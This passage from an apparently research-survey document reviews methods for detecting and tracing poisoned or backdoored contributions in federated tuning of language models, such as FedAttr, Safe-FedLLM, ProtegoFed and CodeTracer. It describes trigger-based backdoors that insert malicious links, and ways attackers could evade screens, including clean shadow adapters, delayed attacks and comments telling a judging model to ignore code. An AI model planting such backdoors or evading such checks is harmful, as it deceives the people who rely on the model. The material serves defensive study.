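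Each member has a secret number u, tied to its registration. For every submission, the member splits its update between two servers, which jointly check that the update is no longer than an agreed bound. The member also attaches two values derived from u. One is a pseudonym that stays the same within a round and changes between rounds, so the servers can detect a member submitting twice in one round. The other is an encrypted tag, g^u, where g is a public number. A proof ties everything in the submission to the same u.

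Most submissions stay closed for good. A duplicate, or an update that both servers reject as too long, counts as a fault and goes through two stages:

1. A tracing committee decrypts the tag, U = g^u. It is the same for all of a member's faults, so a public log can count them, but it isn't in the membership directory.
2. Once the log holds q faults with the same tag, a second committee raises U to its own secret power κ. The result, U^κ, is the member's entry in the directory.

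The member registers K^u, where K = g^κ is public. This equals U^κ, so the directory can hold the entry without storing U. As a toy example, suppose g = 2, u = 3 and κ = 4, and only remainders after division by 23 are kept. The tag U is 2³ = 8, and K is 2⁴ = 16. Both K^u = 16³ and U^κ = 8⁴ come to 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the second committee computes the same entry that the member registered.

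The overhead is small. Creating a submission takes about 2.1 milliseconds, checking it takes 3.0, and each of the two stages of opening takes less than 4.3. The extra data total 1,248 bytes. These figures exclude training, networking and the length check.

Privacy holds only if the two servers follow the protocol and do not collude, and if each committee has fewer corrupt members than its threshold. The cryptography does not enforce the minimum fault count q. The protocol relies on honest members of the second committee to count the faults before they help name anyone, so a corrupt quorum could name someone after a single fault.

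VeilFL catches a client that multiplies its update by ten, if the bound on update length is tight enough. It doesn't catch a client that trains on poisoned data and sends an update of normal length, which Mishra and colleagues consider out of scope. It also can't trace a misclassification back to the clients that caused it, because their updates were accepted and the protocol never opens accepted updates.

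A future version could treat a high responsibility score as a third kind of fault. Requiring several faults would protect members who were flagged once by chance, but the FedMAST tests suggest it would not protect honest members who are flagged repeatedly.

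## Evidence from language models and real deployments

Most results so far come from classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. When several organisations tune a language model together, the clients send a different kind of update, and an auditor starts from a faulty piece of text instead of a wrong label.

### What changes with language models

Organisations usually start from an existing language model and fine-tune it. The common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. For each such matrix W, the tuned model uses W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has 16.8 million entries, but a B with eight columns and an A with eight rows together have only 65,536. Clients send only these small matrices, called adapters.

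Adapters make a tracing record much smaller. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tuned a model with 8 billion parameters using adapters with 3.41 million entries. At four bytes per entry, saving the adapters of 100 clients at 150 checkpoints would take about 205 gigabytes, compared with 480 terabytes for full updates.

The way adapters are initialized also affects tracing. If G is the gradient of the loss for W, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. Training usually starts with B at zero and A random, so A's gradient is initially zero for every example and contains no information about the data. B's gradient does contain information, but it also depends on the random A.

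For a language model, the auditor's event is a prompt and an answer. The loss on an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a 100-token answer ends with a ten-token link to a malicious website. If the auditor uses the loss on the whole answer, clients who taught the model to write the other 90 tokens also get some of the responsibility. Using only the link's tokens would avoid this, but a subtly wrong medical answer may have no separate harmful part. *ProToken* (2026), which attributes generated text to clients token by token, notes that an answer may come from what the model learned before the clients tuned it, in which case no client is responsible.

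### FedAttr: finding watermarked text

Zhang and colleagues tested FLForensics on watermarked text to compare it with their own protocol, FedAttr. In their setup, the owner of the licensed text holds a key that detects the watermark in a model, and the clients don't try to hide anything.

The server uses secure aggregation, so it sees only sums of updates. To estimate client A's update, it requests the sum for A and five random other clients, then subtracts the sum for five random clients that exclude A. If A sends 5 and the two groups of others add up to 11 and 10, the difference is (5 + 11) − 10 = 6. The server averages five such differences, and the other clients' updates cancel on average.

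The text's owner then measures how much the estimated update strengthens the watermark:

z(i, t) = score(w(t) + ĝ(i, t)) − score(w(t)).

Subtracting the second score is essential because the shared model has already learned the watermark from earlier rounds, so any client's model appears to contain it. When Zhang and colleagues left out the subtraction, they wrongly flagged 57% to 71% of the other clients, even with access to the exact updates. FedAttr adds up z over T rounds, divides by √T, and flags a client if the result exceeds 4.

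In the comparison with FLForensics, the ten clients tuned a 3-billion-parameter model for five rounds. FedAttr found all three clients that had used watermarked text and flagged no other clients, with both kinds of watermark and two ways of combining adapters. The tests included 84 judgments of innocent clients, so a true false-positive rate of 3.5% would be plausible even if the judgments were independent. On very uneven data, FedAttr found only 67% of the clients that had used watermarked text. On still more uneven data, it also flagged 11% of the innocent clients.

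Longer training could cause more false positives. Innocent clients' average score per round stayed within 1.2 of zero. If an innocent client's true average were 1.2, its combined score would pass 4 after 12 rounds, so a fixed threshold isn't safe for every length of training.

The privacy protection also seems weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They prove a limit on what one estimate reveals about a client's update. But with ten clients, the server receives 100 different sums of the same ten updates in every round, and it can combine them to work out individual updates. For example, if A + B = 7, B + C = 9 and A + C = 8, then A must be 3. With 100 random groups, the server could almost certainly calculate every update exactly.

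An auditor could adapt FedAttr to trace poison by replacing the watermark score with the negative loss on the harmful answer. Then z would measure how much one client's update reduces that loss, which gradient-similarity scores approximate. The server would have to save its estimates until an event occurred. Zhang and colleagues tested neither this adaptation nor clients who try to avoid detection.

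### Recognising malicious clients from small parts of an update

Safe-FedLLM screens clients during training, as the classifier screens do, but its detector is trained in advance. Tao and colleagues fit a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. The probe uses only the B matrices in the model's first layer. The server gives less weight to clients whose updates the probe classifies as malicious.

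In the tests, the malicious clients trained on harmful answers to make the model comply with dangerous requests. Three of the ten clients took part in each round. The table covers one combination of datasets, with three malicious clients unless stated otherwise. It gives two safety scores out of 100, one from matching patterns in the answers and one from a language model that judges them.

| Training | Pattern score | Judge score |
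|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 91 | 76 |
| No defence | 52 | 15 |
| Best of seven existing defences on each score | 62 | 21 |
| Safe-FedLLM, using final updates | 84 | 66 |
| Safe-FedLLM, using every local step | 89 | 76 |
| Safe-FedLLM, using a shadow adapter | 92 | 77 |

The existing defences, including FLAME and FoolsGold, barely helped. Safe-FedLLM did much better, but its results depend on strong assumptions. Its probe was trained on other examples from the datasets that supplied the attacks, so the attacks resembled its training data. The probe also needs every client to start with the same random A that was used in its training, because B's gradient depends on A.

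The shadow version has a more serious weakness, because each client trains a second adapter that the server uses only for detection. A malicious client could train this adapter on clean data and the real one on harmful data. The other two versions stop updating each client's weight after 20 rounds, because the probe becomes less accurate as the model changes. A client could therefore behave honestly for those rounds and attack afterwards.

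*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) screens clients without needing labelled attacks. It uses the model's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network and contain relatively few parameters. The server compares each client's changes to these layers with the median of the latest changes from all clients seen so far. If the round's clients seem to form two groups, the server keeps the group closer to the median.

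Li and colleagues tested FedLNS with 200 clients and three kinds of language model trained from scratch. In an indiscriminate attack, up to 40% of the clients replaced every token the model was meant to predict with a random one. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. For the GPT-style model on evenly distributed text, perplexity was 1,247 without malicious clients and 1,282 with 40%. The best existing defence reached 1,450.

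These are very weak language models, and low perplexity doesn't show that the screen rejected the right clients. A variant that always splits the clients into two groups and rejects one gave nearly identical results. Li and colleagues also exclude attackers who imitate honest changes to the normalisation layers.

*FedGraph* (2026) argues that in backdoor attacks on jointly tuned language models, malicious updates cluster together because the attackers share a goal, while honest updates spread out. A screen that accepts the most compact group of updates could then keep the attackers and reject honest clients.

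### When every client holds some of the poison

All these methods assume that some clients are malicious. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) argues that a practical threat may instead come from untrusted data held by honest clients. Companies often collect training text from users, websites and outside suppliers, and an attacker can plant poisoned text in any of these sources.

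Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, tested federated learning with 25 honest clients, each with poison in 10% of its data. The poison taught the model to add a malicious link to its answers whenever a question contained the trigger. With rare words as the trigger, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on one set of questions. Five defences that screen or robustly combine client updates left the success rate at 90% to 98%. Because every client had the same share of poison, these defences had little in the updates to tell clients apart.

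ProtegoFed looks for poisoned examples instead, before training starts:

1. Each client calculates the gradient of every example for one B matrix in the last layer. It applies a cosine transform, which separates broad patterns in the gradient from fine detail, and clusters the results.
2. The client sends the server the average of its largest cluster, which should contain mostly clean data.
3. The server clusters these averages and sends back the average of the largest group.
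4. Each client adds this global average to its own data, clusters again, and keeps only the examples in the same cluster as the global average.

The last two steps help clients whose own data are mostly poisoned, because their largest cluster is then the poisoned one. Across four datasets and four attacks, ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attacks' success to zero. It also removed clean examples, which made up about a quarter of the removed data in the worst of these tests and nearly half with a smaller model. The method fails if most of the data on every client carry the same poison.

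ProtegoFed's results depended heavily on which parameters it used. On one dataset, it found all the poisoned examples using B in the last layer, 82% using a middle layer and 28% using the first. This somewhat supports recording late layers for text, although the studies of corrupted language data favoured other layers. Using A in the last layer found only 37%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to A's random starting values, but a simpler explanation is that A's gradient is zero before training starts.

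Tracing the poison to clients would help little here. Removing one client leaves 96% of the poison, so retraining from scratch without each client in turn would probably clear all 25. Their gradient-similarity scores would be similar and their Shapley values about equal. If FLForensics put them all in one cluster, it would flag all 25. That would be causally correct, since they all supplied data that helped produce the error, but none of them planted the poison.

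"The responsible contributor" could therefore mean the client who passed on the data or the outsider who poisoned it. To find the outsider, clients would need to record where each example came from and compare the sources of the examples they flagged. If most came from one supplier, that supplier would be the natural suspect. ProtegoFed only removes the flagged examples. A responsibility score can't show whether a client should have checked its data more carefully, because that depends on what the parties had agreed.

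In other cases, the culprit may be the server rather than a client or a supplier. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a malicious server that reconstructs realistic training examples from clients' updates and uses them to plant a backdoor.

### Tracing without saved gradients

*Beware What You Autocomplete* studies the case in which the model's provider kept the training files but no gradients. An attacker has put poisoned code in public repositories, and the model suggests insecure code to a programmer. The tracing method, CodeTracer, works in three stages:

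1. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour in the suggestion, including ways of disguising it. This description is called a fingerprint.
2. A search compares the unsafe code with each function in the training files and selects the 500 most similar files.
3. The language model decides whether each of these files behaves in the same unsafe way as the fingerprint.

The tests covered eight backdoor attacks and three kinds of insecure code, with 80,000 clean files. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files it flagged reduced the attacks' success rates from 17–89% to 3% or less. Each audit took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. CodeTracer also remained effective when attackers padded the unsafe functions with irrelevant code or added comments telling the language model to ignore them.

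In the seven of eight attacks that used only 20 poisoned files, CodeTracer also flagged 25 to 72 clean files, so 56% to 78% of the files it flagged were clean. Its false-positive rate misleadingly rounds to zero because there were so many clean files. CodeTracer looks for similar behaviour and does not test whether a file influenced the model, so an honest programmer who wrote the same kind of insecure code could easily come under suspicion.

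CodeTracer flags files rather than contributors, but counting each contributor's flagged files might help identify who supplied the poison. Suppose ten contributors supplied equal amounts of code, and the auditor flagged 20 poisoned files and 40 clean ones. If one contributor supplied all the poison, that contributor would have about 24 flagged files and the others about four each. If five contributors supplied equal shares of the poison, each would have about eight flagged files, which is harder to distinguish from the four that an honest contributor would have.

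In federated learning, the auditor can't read the files, but clients could search their own data for the fingerprint. Without something like Arc's commitments, a guilty client could leave the poisoned files out of the search.

### Software and deployed systems

*TraceFL*, by Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, presents research software for finding which clients contributed most to a federated classifier's prediction. The software works with datasets from Flower, a widely used federated-learning toolkit. The method relies on the shared model's weights being an average of the clients' weights. A neuron's output before its activation function is therefore an average of what the clients' versions would produce. TraceFL multiplies each client's part of that output by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that neuron, then adds up the results over all active neurons.

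In tests on images and text, including medical scans, a method that Gill and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in 2025 identified the responsible clients for about 99% of predictions. They did not test it on poisoned clients. Poison could be harder to trace, because every client starts a round from the same shared model. If that model has already learned a backdoor, each client's weights contain it, much as every client's model appeared watermarked in the FedAttr tests. Using the clients' updates instead of their full weights might help.

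TraceFL also needs each client's model, so it would not work with ordinary secure aggregation. It ranks the clients but has no rule for accusing any of them.

These tracing results all come from experiments. None of the studies documents poisoning in a working federation or consortium, or a case in which an operator traced a real failure to a contributor. They also do not examine the audit procedures of medical and financial consortia or compare the tracing features of common federated-learning packages. Real cases may exist, but finding them would take a separate search of incident reports, consortium rules and software documentation.

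A consortium could test its audit by having one or two members secretly add a harmless watermark or backdoor to a trial model, then asking the auditor to identify them. Repeating this with different members would show how often the auditor identifies the right ones and how often it accuses others, on the consortium's own uneven data.
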